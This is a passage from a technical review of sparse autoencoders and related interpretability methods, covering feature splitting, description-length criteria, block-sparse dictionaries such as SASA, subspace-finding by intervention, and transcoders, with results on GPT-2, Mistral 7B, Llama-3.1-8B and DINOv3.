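The second theorem from Dalili and Mahdavi supplies such a pressure for SAEs trained with L1. It starts from a dictionary that already contains a perpendicular basis for the feature, so nothing is missing, and shows that one more direction inside the same subspace still lowers the loss. The loss of a dictionary $D$ is its average over activations $h$, with the best possible coefficients $a$ for each:

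$$R(D)=\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert h-Da\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1\Big]$$

For example, let $h=(4,3)$ and $\lambda=1$. With perpendicular directions, we can optimise each coefficient separately. For the first coordinate, the loss $\tfrac12(4-a)^2+a$ is smallest at $a=3$, because increasing $a$ up to that point reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Likewise, the second coefficient is 2. The penalty shrinks both coefficients by $\lambda$, so the reconstruction falls short by $(1,1)$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1+1)+3+2=6$.

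The shortfall has length $\sqrt2$ and points along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. If we add this direction, a small coefficient on it reduces the squared-error term at a rate of $\sqrt2$ and raises the penalty at a rate of 1. With the old coefficients held fixed, the loss falls until the new coefficient reaches $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, where the loss is 5.91. The proof uses this reduction. Readjusting all three coefficients lowers the loss further, to 4.66, with 0.41 on the first axis, 3.66 on the diagonal and nothing on the second axis. Two directions are then active, as they were before we added the diagonal, so L0 hasn't changed.

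The general argument has the same form. When every coordinate of $h$ exceeds $\lambda$ in size, shrinkage leaves a shortfall of $\lambda$ in each coordinate, with the sign of that coordinate. A new unit direction with coordinates $c$ overlaps this shortfall by $\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$ on all inputs whose signs match those of $c$. For a unit vector, $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is greater than 1 unless the vector lies on an axis, so the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. On other inputs, the new coefficient can stay at zero, which does no harm. The average loss therefore falls by at least

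$$\tfrac12\lambda^2(\lVert c\rVert_1-1)^2\,P$$

where $P$ is the probability of an input whose signs match and whose coordinates are all large enough. $P$ is positive as long as $\lambda<t/\sqrt d$.

A dictionary of fixed size has the same problem. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if its spare directions are copies of basis directions, turning one copy towards the diagonal lowers the loss, however small the angle. Gradient descent can therefore move away from the solution in which every direction is a basis direction.

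These results assume a single feature whose activations cover the whole sphere evenly, with optimal coefficients for every input. A real SAE computes its coefficients with one matrix and a ReLU, on activations in which many features overlap. The proof also depends on shrinkage, so it doesn't carry over to TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest coefficients, set the rest to zero and have no L1 penalty. It also doesn't determine how many directions the best dictionary has. The circle suggests that the pressure to add directions is strong at first and then fades, since going from two directions to four removes about 80% of the excess L1. Removing the rest is worth little if another feature could use the extra directions.

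### Splitting when the budget is too small

Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK SAEs on synthetic data with known feature subspaces. Each 768-dimensional activation was the sum of four out of 256 features, plus a little noise. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. The SAEs had 4,096 directions and trained on about 12 million activations, with an L0 of either 64 or 32. For each feature, they projected the contribution of every active direction onto the feature's subspace and counted the directions that made up 90% of the total squared length.

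| Dimension of the feature | Directions at L0 = 64 | Directions at L0 = 32 | Variance explained at 64 | Variance explained at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

At an L0 of 64, the SAE used about two directions per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one direction for positive values and another for negative ones. Halving L0 made little difference for features with up to 12 dimensions, but it raised the number of directions for the 16-dimensional features from 31.8 to 646.8.

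The jump agrees with the theory that a shortage of active directions affects the largest features first. Four such features on one input would need 64 coordinates. But the covering theorem concerns dictionaries that keep the error small, and here the variance explained within the subspace fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. The SAE reconstructed these features poorly as well as spreading them across more directions. Some of the 646.8 directions may also belong to other features, since any direction that overlaps the subspace adds to the total, and these overlaps count for more when the feature's own reconstruction is poor.

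Published SAEs show milder redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in one SAE for Mistral 7B and one for GPT-2, then divided the number of directions in each group by the number of dimensions that held 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. A typical group therefore has about twice as many directions as a basis would, far fewer than the covering theorem gives for one active direction.

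### When a fixed dictionary keeps a feature together

A theorem from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, seems at first to point the other way. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface, such as the circle, that lies inside a subspace of $k$ dimensions. A dictionary captures it compactly if the same $k$ directions rebuild every point on it. The theorem assumes that the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span the subspace, and that no two directions in the whole dictionary overlap by more than some amount $\mu$, with

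$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

If the total reconstruction error is also small, those $k$ directions account for nearly all of the reconstruction of every point. The overlap must stay below 1/3 for a plane and below 1/11 for a six-dimensional subspace.

The theorem on compact capture is consistent with the L1 theorem because it limits how much dictionary directions can overlap. Any further direction inside a subspace with $k$ perpendicular basis directions overlaps at least one of them by $1/\sqrt k$ or more, which is always above the limit. In a plane, for example, the diagonal overlaps both axes by 0.71. The theorem on compact capture therefore covers only dictionaries without redundant directions, and the L1 theorem explains why training would add them.

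In their proof, Bhalla and colleagues also replace the SAE's encoder with an idealised one, orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the activation, refits the coefficients, and repeats the search on the remainder. A trained encoder computes all its coefficients in one pass and may select worse directions. The theorem therefore shows that compact capture is possible with a suitable dictionary, but it doesn't show whether training finds such a dictionary or whether the trained encoder uses it properly.

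Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on 48 synthetic manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, each spanning at most four dimensions. They added four manifolds at a time in a 128-dimensional space and trained TopK SAEs with 512 directions, of which between 3 and 25 were active. The SAEs were best at capturing a manifold with a small group of directions when the number of active directions was intermediate. With too few active, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces and shared directions between unrelated manifolds. With too many, redundant directions became active together and no small group accounted for the manifold, which they call dilution. Allowing more active directions than a feature has dimensions therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE keeps the feature whole.

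In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained five types of SAE with up to 65,536 directions and examined concepts such as days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For each concept they kept only the most useful directions and measured how well these rebuilt the activations. The fit kept improving well after the number of directions passed the manifold's dimension, then levelled off, so the SAEs had diluted these features too. Most of the SAEs represented years with some directions that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. The five types included TopK SAEs, so L1 shrinkage can't be the only cause of the dilution.

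The directions an SAE learns for a manifold are partly arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual directions matched weakly across SAEs, but the codes for points on a given manifold agreed closely. The SAEs had divided the same manifold in different places.

To recover the whole shape, a researcher has to find which directions belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point the same way, but this misses directions that cover opposite sides of a circle. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which directions tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This clearly separated the groups for colours, days and temperatures, while grouping by similarity of direction did not. Bhalla and colleagues used only three directions for each concept in this comparison, and they regard regrouping as a workaround because many directions respond to a mixture of things.

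### Features that survive in wider dictionaries

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present evidence that features do not keep breaking up as dictionaries grow. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes, as feature splitting would predict, but returned in even larger SAEs alongside their narrower versions. For three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species), one of the two largest SAE sizes best recovered the features at every level.

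Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which every activation is a sparse sum of fixed, one-dimensional "atomic" features. They prove that if the strengths of these features vary freely enough, no finite dictionary that meets their technical conditions can reconstruct every input exactly with fewer active directions. The covering theorem implies something similar, since its bound grows without limit as the error approaches zero. A larger dictionary can lower L0 only if it allows some error or if the strengths take only a few values.

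Their findings show that splitting is less general than commonly believed, at least in embedding models, but they don't show what happens to a circle. The theory gives each feature a single direction, and Peng and colleagues note that a dictionary cannot separate two features that always occur together. The two coordinates of a circle almost always do, since both are nonzero at all but four points. The 70% of features that persist may well be one-dimensional, and planes and curves may continue to split.

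### Adding the index bits

The obvious fix for L0 is to count the index bits too. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as MDL-SAE, a method for choosing between trained SAEs that adds no new penalty during training. The researcher first sets a limit on reconstruction error and trains SAEs of different widths and L0 values that meet it. The researcher then rounds the coefficients as coarsely as the limit allows and computes the entropy of each direction's rounded coefficient, including zeros. This entropy is the average number of bits an ideal code needs to send the coefficient. The researcher chooses the SAE with the smallest total entropy across directions.

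Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They held the mean squared error at 0.0150 and found that about 5 bits per nonzero coefficient were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only 0.0001. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because they needed many coefficients, and their directions looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because naming each direction took more bits. Choosing by L0 alone would have selected these wide SAEs, whose directions resembled whole digits memorised from the dataset. The SAEs with the shortest description were between these extremes, and their directions looked like pen strokes shared by several digits.

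The total leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which matter for a dataset as small as MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At the precision of $\tfrac12\log_2N$ bits per number, storing a dictionary of 1,000 directions would add about 100 bits per image. Including these bits would shift the optimum towards narrower SAEs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand each unit without knowing which others are active, so that the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. Otherwise, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 directions would have about 312 million pairs to check for interactions. The requirement also determines how to count complexity, because the total description length becomes the sum of the units' lengths.

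Whether this removes the incentive to split depends on how the parts of a feature are related. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. A dictionary can contain one direction for each, or three directions for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has a lower L0. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the bits per input work out as follows:

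| How often A and B occur together | L0, two directions | L0, three directions | Bits, two directions | Bits, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

When A and B are independent, description length favours the two original directions, but L0 does not. When they are correlated, description length also favours splitting, because coding A and B separately sends some information twice and the split dictionary avoids part of this repetition. A joint code for the pair would need 0.848 bits, fewer than either dictionary.

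The same thing happens with a circle, because its coordinates are strongly dependent. Suppose the circle is active on one input in a thousand and the error must stay below 0.01. Coding two perpendicular directions separately takes about 37 bits per occurrence, because each needs its own name and coordinate. The dictionary with 158 directions takes about 20 bits. By this measure the circle should split, even though naming the plane once and giving an angle would also take about 20 bits. Dependence between coordinates is part of Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature. An MDL-SAE built from single directions can therefore encourage splitting a multidimensional feature, even though it discourages splitting when the parts are independent.

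Independent additivity allows units larger than a single direction. Ayonrinde and colleagues let directions form trees, in which a "bird" direction can be active only if "animal" is, and a reader interprets each tree as a whole. If 10% of inputs mention animals and half of those mention birds, the tree takes 0.569 bits per input, while separate directions for birds and other animals take 0.573. The tree has a higher L0, 0.15 against 0.10, so minimising L0 would favour the separate directions. They also mention autoencoders in which all the directions of a subspace become active together, so the circle's two coordinates could share one name.

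## One charge for a whole subspace

Block sparsity counts all the directions of a subspace as one unit. The dictionary consists of blocks of $r$ directions each, and a method limits or penalizes the number of active blocks. An active block counts once however many of its $r$ coordinates it uses, so extra directions inside a feature's plane no longer lower the total.

### Choosing blocks by their length

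Dalili and Mahdavi call their version the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). Each of its $K$ blocks has an encoder matrix $E_k$ with $r$ rows and a decoder matrix $D_k$ with $r$ columns. The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into $r$ coordinates, $p_k=E_kh$. SASA keeps the $s$ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. If $T$ is the set of blocks it keeps, the reconstruction is

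$$\hat h=\sum_{k\in T}D_kE_kh$$

Suppose two blocks of width two have coordinates $(3,4)$ and $(4.8,0)$. Their lengths are 5 and 4.8, so SASA ranks the first block higher, although its L1 norm is 7 and the second's is only 4.8. Rotating the axes inside the first block could turn $(3,4)$ into $(5,0)$, which would lower its L1 norm to 5 without changing its length. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, point out that a charge on a block is independent of the choice of axes only if it depends on this length alone. Like SASA, they leave out the ReLU, because cutting off negative coordinates would confine a block to part of its subspace.

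SASA also penalizes surplus directions inside the blocks. During training, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\lVert D_kE_k\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. A map that copies a plane unchanged and deletes everything else has two singular values of 1, so its nuclear norm is 2. For a map that copies a line, it is 1. The nuclear norm stands in for rank much as L1 stands in for L0, since it falls smoothly as a block weakens one of its directions. The sum covers every block in the dictionary, active or not. It therefore resembles a storage charge more than a charge for each use.

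### When one block recovers a whole feature

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this loss keeps a feature in one block in a simple case, where the activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ inside a $d$-dimensional subspace, every block has at least $d$ directions, and only one block may be active. If $0 < \lambda < t^2/d$, every solution with the lowest expected loss sends almost all activations to the same block, and that block's map writes to exactly the feature's subspace.

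A circle of radius 1 with $\lambda=0.1$ shows why. The best single block copies the plane at 0.9 of its original size, for an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, or 0.19 in total. If two blocks split the circle, each taking two opposite quarters, the lowest total is 0.33, because the points in each pair of quarters still vary in both dimensions and each block needs two singular values of its own. Without the penalty, both arrangements would reconstruct the circle exactly and tie. Counting active blocks would not separate them either, since each point uses one block in both cases, so the nuclear norm is what makes splitting worse in this setting.

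The theorem covers one feature without noise and describes the best solution, which training may not reach. Real activations contain many features at once, so SASA has to pick several blocks correctly in one encoder pass. Dalili and Mahdavi leave that case to later work.

In the synthetic experiments, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 scattered each 16-dimensional feature over hundreds of directions. At the same L0, SASA needed 2.1 blocks of width eight per feature, close to the minimum of two. It explained 83.0% of the variance within those features, against 47.1% for the TopK SAE. SASA did worse on one-dimensional features, explaining 91.6% against 99.6%. These runs left out the nuclear norm penalty that the theorem requires, so the blocks kept large features together without it.

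### Absorption and prediction in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs on activations from GPT-2, training each with three random seeds. The three were TopK, which limits the number of active directions per token, BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. All four methods used 24,576 directions and 300 million training tokens. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six and activated 20 blocks per token, so every method used about 120 coordinates per token. The comparison matched the number of coordinates but not the number of bits needed to identify which ones were active.

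The comparison used five measures:

- The CE score shows how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations. It is 100% if the predictions are as good as with the original activations and 0% if they are as bad as with all activations set to zero.
- First-letter absorption concerns units that should respond to every word with a given first letter. A unit for words starting with L might stay silent on "lion" because a unit for lions carries that information instead. Full absorption is the share of cases in which all the letter's main units are silent and another unit accounts for at least 40% of the letter's signal. Mean absorption also counts partial cases.
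- Family absorption applies the same test to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.
- Member prediction picks the units that best detect a family and tests whether their coordinates also reveal which member is present, for example which weekday. Each method may use up to six directions, which is one SASA block or six ordinary units.
- AutoInterp asks a language model to describe a unit from examples, then scores how well the description predicts where else the unit is active.

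| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| CE score (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Full first-letter absorption (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4–35.0% |
| Mean family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4–55.2% |
| Member prediction (higher is better) | 86.2% | at most 68.9% |
| AutoInterp (higher is better) | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

SASA's reconstructions degrade GPT-2's predictions three to four times as much as those of the ordinary SAEs, though the effect is small in all cases. In exchange, its units miss fewer of the inputs they should respond to and hold more information about them.

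Dalili and Mahdavi measured first-letter absorption by scoring SASA's coordinates one at a time, so a block had no advantage from its size. For family absorption, they scored a whole block against a single direction, and a six-dimensional block can follow a concept in more ways. Most of SASA's advantage on families depends on block width. With blocks of two directions instead of six, mean family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE, while mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

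The first-letter result depends on L0 instead. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK had lower full absorption than SASA (14.8% against 16.3%). SASA's lead in member prediction also shrank from 17 points to 8 when each method could use 24 directions. The training set-ups differed slightly too, because only SASA normalised its inputs and gradually raised its learning rate at the start.

### Unrelated features in one block

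Merging unrelated features has a drawback in ordinary dictionaries that disappears when the coordinates within a block aren't counted. Peng and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an invented word, "sidewalktree", for a tree beside a sidewalk. The word shortens the description when the two occur together, but describing a tree alone requires a second word to cancel the sidewalk. A single direction that stands for two features has the same problem. A block of two directions avoids this, because the coordinates $(1,0)$ describe the tree and $(1,1)$ describe both. Merging the two features into a block therefore makes room for another block whenever they occur together, and takes no extra room when they don't.

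The nuclear norm does not prevent the merger. If one map copies the tree direction and another copies a perpendicular sidewalk direction, each has a nuclear norm of 1. The merged map has two singular values of 1, so its nuclear norm is 2, the sum of the separate norms. If the directions overlap, the merged map's nuclear norm can be smaller than that sum but never larger. The penalty therefore discourages directions that do little for reconstruction, but it does not discourage combining useful directions that are unrelated.

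The main obstacle to merging is interference. When only the tree is present, the sidewalk coordinate still picks up other features' contributions along its direction. If other blocks already reconstruct those features, the merged block adds these contributions a second time.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested how well the penalty adjusts a block's rank to the dimension of its feature. They made synthetic activations from 128 features, each with one to eight dimensions, and eight features occurred at a time. SASA had 128 blocks of width ten and could activate eight at a time, enough for each feature to have its own block. They measured the effective rank of each block's map, which is the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least 90% of the sum of all the squares. The penalty lowered this rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features, and from 8.1 to 7.9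 for blocks matched to eight-dimensional ones. It also lowered the share of variance explained from 98.3% to 97.2%.

The penalty thus removes some surplus directions but leaves about three in a block that needs only one direction. A stronger penalty would remove more, but would also shrink directions that the larger features need. The effective rank here describes the weights, so the surplus directions may carry little activity. But a block could still use them for unrelated material, and the number of active blocks would not show whether it does.

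One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own region of the block's six-dimensional subspace. The block could represent a single feature for time or four features that often appear in the same texts. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that combining related values makes a block harder to describe in a sentence, which may explain the lower AutoInterp score.

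### Charges for blocks of different widths

SASA uses blocks of a single width, as does every model that Fel and colleagues trained. In a dictionary with mixed widths, selecting blocks by length would favour wide ones. Suppose interference from other features gives every coordinate a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared length of a block of width $r$ then averages $r\sigma^2$ even when its feature is absent. For normally distributed errors, the average length is $0.8\sigma$ with one coordinate, $1.9\sigma$ with four and $3.9\sigma$ with sixteen. A block of width 16 whose feature is absent would therefore usually be selected over a one-dimensional block whose feature is present with strength $3\sigma$.

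Keeping the blocks with the longest coordinate vectors favors wide blocks even when there are no errors. If one block's subspace contains another's, and both use perpendicular axes of unit length, the larger block's vector is at least as long on every input. This rule makes sense for reconstruction, since a longer projection leaves a smaller error, but it doesn't account for how many coordinates produced that length.

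The group lasso offers a way to correct for width. It is a method for regression with grouped variables, which Fel and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Yuan and Lin. Instead of limiting the number of active blocks, it penalizes their lengths. If a block has weight $w$ and the encoder proposes the coordinates $p$, the final coordinates $z$ minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert p-z\rVert^2+\lambda w\lVert z\rVert$$

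The best $z$ points in the same direction as $p$, so only its length $a$ is unknown. The expression becomes $\tfrac12(\lVert p\rVert-a)^2+\lambda wa$, which is smallest at $a=\lVert p\rVert-\lambda w$, or at $a=0$ if that value is negative. A block is therefore active only when $\lVert p\rVert$ exceeds $\lambda w$.

With $w=1$, all blocks have the same threshold, and interference alone activates the wide ones. Interference has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt r$, so the threshold should also grow as $\sqrt r$, which gives the weight $w=\sqrt r$. A block of any width is then active when its root-mean-square coordinate, $\lVert p\rVert/\sqrt r$, exceeds $\lambda$.

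At $\lambda=1.5\sigma$, interference activates an idle one-dimensional block 13% of the time. It activates an idle 16-dimensional block almost always if $w=1$, but only 0.3% of the time if $w=\sqrt r$. The $\sqrt r$ weight overcorrects at this threshold because the length of a vector with many random coordinates stays close to its average.

The square root grows more slowly than a charge for each coordinate and eventually faster than a logarithm:

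| Dimensions | $\log_2 r$ | $\sqrt r$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 64 | 6 | 8 | 64 |

A logarithmic charge suits a block that uses one of its $r$ directions at a time, and a linear charge suits a block whose coordinates all vary freely. The square root is a weight on the block's length, meant to treat wide and narrow blocks alike when they contain only errors.

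The square-root weight can still make the penalty linear in $r$. If all $r$ coordinates have size 1, the block's length is $\sqrt r$, and multiplying by the weight gives $r$, the same as L1. If one coordinate has size 1 and the rest are zero, the weighted penalty is $\sqrt r$, while L1 is 1. The weighted group lasso penalty is never smaller than L1, and the two are equal only when all the coordinates have the same magnitude. It therefore discourages wide blocks that use few of their dimensions along any set of axes.

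Fel and colleagues derive another charge from probabilities. In their model, each block is active with probability $\pi$, an active block's coordinates fall anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ with equal probability, and the activations contain random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The most probable coordinates then minimise half the squared error plus a fixed charge for each active block:

$$\lambda=\sigma^2\ln\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal B_R)\right)$$

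The logarithm splits into an index cost, which depends on $\pi$, and a coordinate cost, which depends on the volume of the ball. For a block that is active once in a thousand inputs, with a radius ten times the noise, the total is 14.3 bits for one dimension, 18.3 for two and 25.6 for four. The index cost is about 10 bits of each total, and each extra dimension adds roughly 4.

These figures use the noise as the unit of length, and the formula's result depends on that choice. Fel and colleagues remark that the charge grows with the dimension of the block, which is true when $R$ is large. When $R = 1$, the charge would shrink beyond five dimensions, because the volume of the ball does. If all blocks in a model have the same dimension, the charge is constant and doesn't affect which block is selected. The same is true of the $\sqrt r$ weight, which Fel and colleagues omit from their group lasso.

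### One unit for two kinds of input

The norm behind the group lasso can also group values of one direction across several inputs. Some models map images and text into one shared space, so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. SAEs trained on such a space often learn separate directions for images and for text. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) counter this with a penalty on matched pairs,

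$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the coefficients of direction $i$ for the picture and the caption. If the picture uses one direction with strength 3 and the caption uses another with strength 4, the penalty is $3+4=7$. If both use the same direction, it is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Kaushik and colleagues also hide parts of the input at random during training. Compared with ordinary SAEs, they found more directions that respond to both kinds of input and fewer that never respond at all, for image and text as well as for audio and text.

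Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a dictionary with separate directions can always be replaced by one whose codes agree better across each pair. Their construction adds one direction for every pair in the data and allows one more active direction per input. The replacement therefore has higher L0 and needs more storage, so an ordinary SAE's training objective does little to favor it. The group here always has one coefficient for each kind of input, which leaves no spare dimensions for unrelated features. But the reduction from 7 to 5 does not depend on whether the direction means the same thing for the picture and the caption.

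### Block width in a vision model

Fel and colleagues used description length to find a suitable block width. They trained 288 models, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions, on DINOv3, a network that represents each small patch of an image as a vector. They compared three types of model. The vanilla type keeps the longest blocks and doesn't constrain the encoder or decoder. The Grassmannian type also keeps the longest blocks, but it requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third type uses the group lasso.

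For each model, Fel and colleagues added up the index, coordinate, error and storage bits per input. They allowed an error of up to 20% of the variance, because at that level DINOv3's activations remained almost as useful for classifying and segmenting images. Estimating depth needed a stricter limit of about 10%.

Widening a block reduces the remaining error but adds coordinates, so the total description length is lowest at an intermediate width. With the 20% limit, this minimum was at two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian models, which had shorter descriptions than SAEs with single directions at every dictionary size. The vanilla models did best with one to three dimensions, while the group lasso models tolerated the widest blocks but left larger errors. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues put more trust in the general advantage of moderate widths than in any exact number.

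Fel and colleagues then measured how many of its dimensions a block uses. One measure, the stable rank, compares the spread in all directions with the spread in the strongest one. It levelled off near three even in blocks of width 16, and they conclude that features in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional on average. By another measure, which gives more weight to the weaker directions, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of width 16 used about two thirds of their dimensions, or roughly ten. Neither measure shows whether the weaker directions hold fine detail of the same feature or pieces of other features.

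A block in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, shows that one feature can span many dimensions. Researchers had found neurons in this network that each respond to curves at particular angles, and SAEs had divided the angles among separate directions, but a single block of width 16 responded at every angle. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's output circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The block uses at least six dimensions, but one angle determines the position in all of them. A charge that grows linearly with the number of coordinates would overestimate the block's complexity, as it does for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

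On synthetic data with known features, blocks also separated distinct features. Fel and colleagues summed four features at a time from a set of 128, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Single blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in their matching features, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE that could use as many directions as the feature had dimensions. The synthetic data matched the assumptions of block sparsity exactly. Fel and colleagues suspect that language would match them less well, though SASA's results suggest that blocks are useful there for at least some families of concepts.

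### Subspaces chosen by intervention

Some methods choose a subspace by its effect on the network's output instead of by reconstruction. Distributed alignment search, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, starts with a guess about a variable that the network computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers and may store the sum of the first two along the way. The method rotates the activation space, takes the first $r$ rotated coordinates from one input and inserts them while the network processes another. If those coordinates hold the partial sum, inserting the 7 from $4+3+6$ into $1+2+5$ should change the answer from 8 to 12. Training adjusts the rotation to make the answers change as predicted.

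Increasing $r$ cannot make the best fit worse as long as a spare direction exists, such as one that later layers ignore, because adding that direction to a subspace that already works leaves the answers unchanged. The fit therefore gives no reason to prefer the smallest subspace that works, so a method meant to find it has to penalize size.

The fit does limit size when extra dimensions hold something the swap should leave alone. Swapping the entire activation vector would also bring in the 6 and give 13 instead of 12. How strict this limit is depends on the test inputs. If the third number were the same in every pair, swapping the whole vector would pass the test perfectly.

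A later version, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, learns the boundary $r$ together with the rotation, so the researcher doesn't have to try each size in turn. It still needs a charge, though. With a fixed charge per dimension, the boundary expands only while each new dimension improves the fit by more than the charge.

Interventions can also test subspaces that another method found. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the SASA block that best detected months in Mistral 7B and removed the activation's component in that block's subspace. On prompts that called for a month, the probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the subspace of another block or a random one left it between 84.7% and 86.1%. The model's answers therefore depend on the block's subspace, but not necessarily on all eight of its dimensions.

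### Dividing the whole space

Distributed alignment search needs a guess about what the network computes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) avoids the need for one by dividing the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces at once. The dimensions of the subspaces add up to the dimension of the space, 768 in GPT-2, so one subspace can gain a dimension only if another loses one.

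Neighbor distance minimization learns a rotation and divides the rotated coordinates into groups. Within each group, it finds each activation's nearest neighbour and adjusts the rotation to shorten the distance between them. Suppose the horizontal plane holds one of three directions at a time, while the vertical axis independently holds one of two directions. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Pairing the vertical axis with one horizontal axis mixes the two sets, and the points spread out over the plane those axes span, leaving neighbours farther apart. Short distances therefore indicate that a subspace contains values that exclude one another, such as the possible identities of the previous word.

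The fixed total does not determine how large each subspace should be. Huang and Hahn want the subspaces to be as independent of one another as possible, but a single subspace with all 768 dimensions would trivially meet that goal because there would be no others for it to depend on. They start with small subspaces of equal size and merge two only if their mutual information, divided by their combined dimension, exceeds a threshold. At their best threshold, 0.04, two subspaces of 32 dimensions merge if their mutual information is above 2.56, while two of 128 dimensions need more than 10.24. Dividing by dimension therefore acts as a penalty on merging that grows linearly with the combined dimension. The threshold also affects the number of units, which ranged from about 9 per layer at 0.02 to about 14 at 0.05.

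Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2, using tasks for which earlier research had traced the model's inner workings. One prompt reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a valid completion is a year after 32. They replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value for a prompt about 1701. In a division into 13 subspaces, replacing the activation in one with 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points. The largest subspace, with 128 dimensions, lowered it by 5 points, and none of the others lowered it by more than 2.

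They summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has all the effect. Because one huge subspace would score well by containing everything, they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension, and again after dividing by its variance. Their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests and all three versions, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE directions and 0.21 for a random rotation. On two of the tests, the SAE clusters scored higher before any division.

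Dividing the whole space also forces every dimension into some unit, whether or not a feature needs it. In one of Huang and Hahn's synthetic tests, two groups of features each occupied five dimensions of a 12-dimensional space. The method separated the groups but gave each a six-dimensional subspace, because the two spare dimensions had to be assigned too. In GPT-2, the smallest subspaces have 32 dimensions, so a unit that contains the weekday plane has at least 30 other dimensions. Every subspace has a value on every input, so the number of active units never changes and cannot show that one input is simpler than another.

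## Transcoders and mixtures of low-rank maps

Subspaces describe where an activation can lie. To describe what a layer does to an activation, we need units that map one activation to another. These units are matrices, so we have to decide how their rank counts toward complexity.

### A transcoder unit as a gated rank-one map

An active transcoder unit, which researchers also call a latent, applies the rank-one matrix $d_i e_i^\top$ and adds a constant, where $e_i$ is its encoder vector and $d_i$ its decoder vector. In the design of Dunefsky and colleagues, the output for a given set $A$ of active latents is therefore

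$$\mathrm{TC}(x)=\Big(\sum_{i\in A} d_i e_i^\top\Big)x+c_A$$

With $k$ active latents, the matrix in brackets has rank at most $k$. If a layer's output responds to small changes of the input in $r$ independent directions, the transcoder needs at least $r$ active latents to respond in the same way, and each of them adds one to L0.

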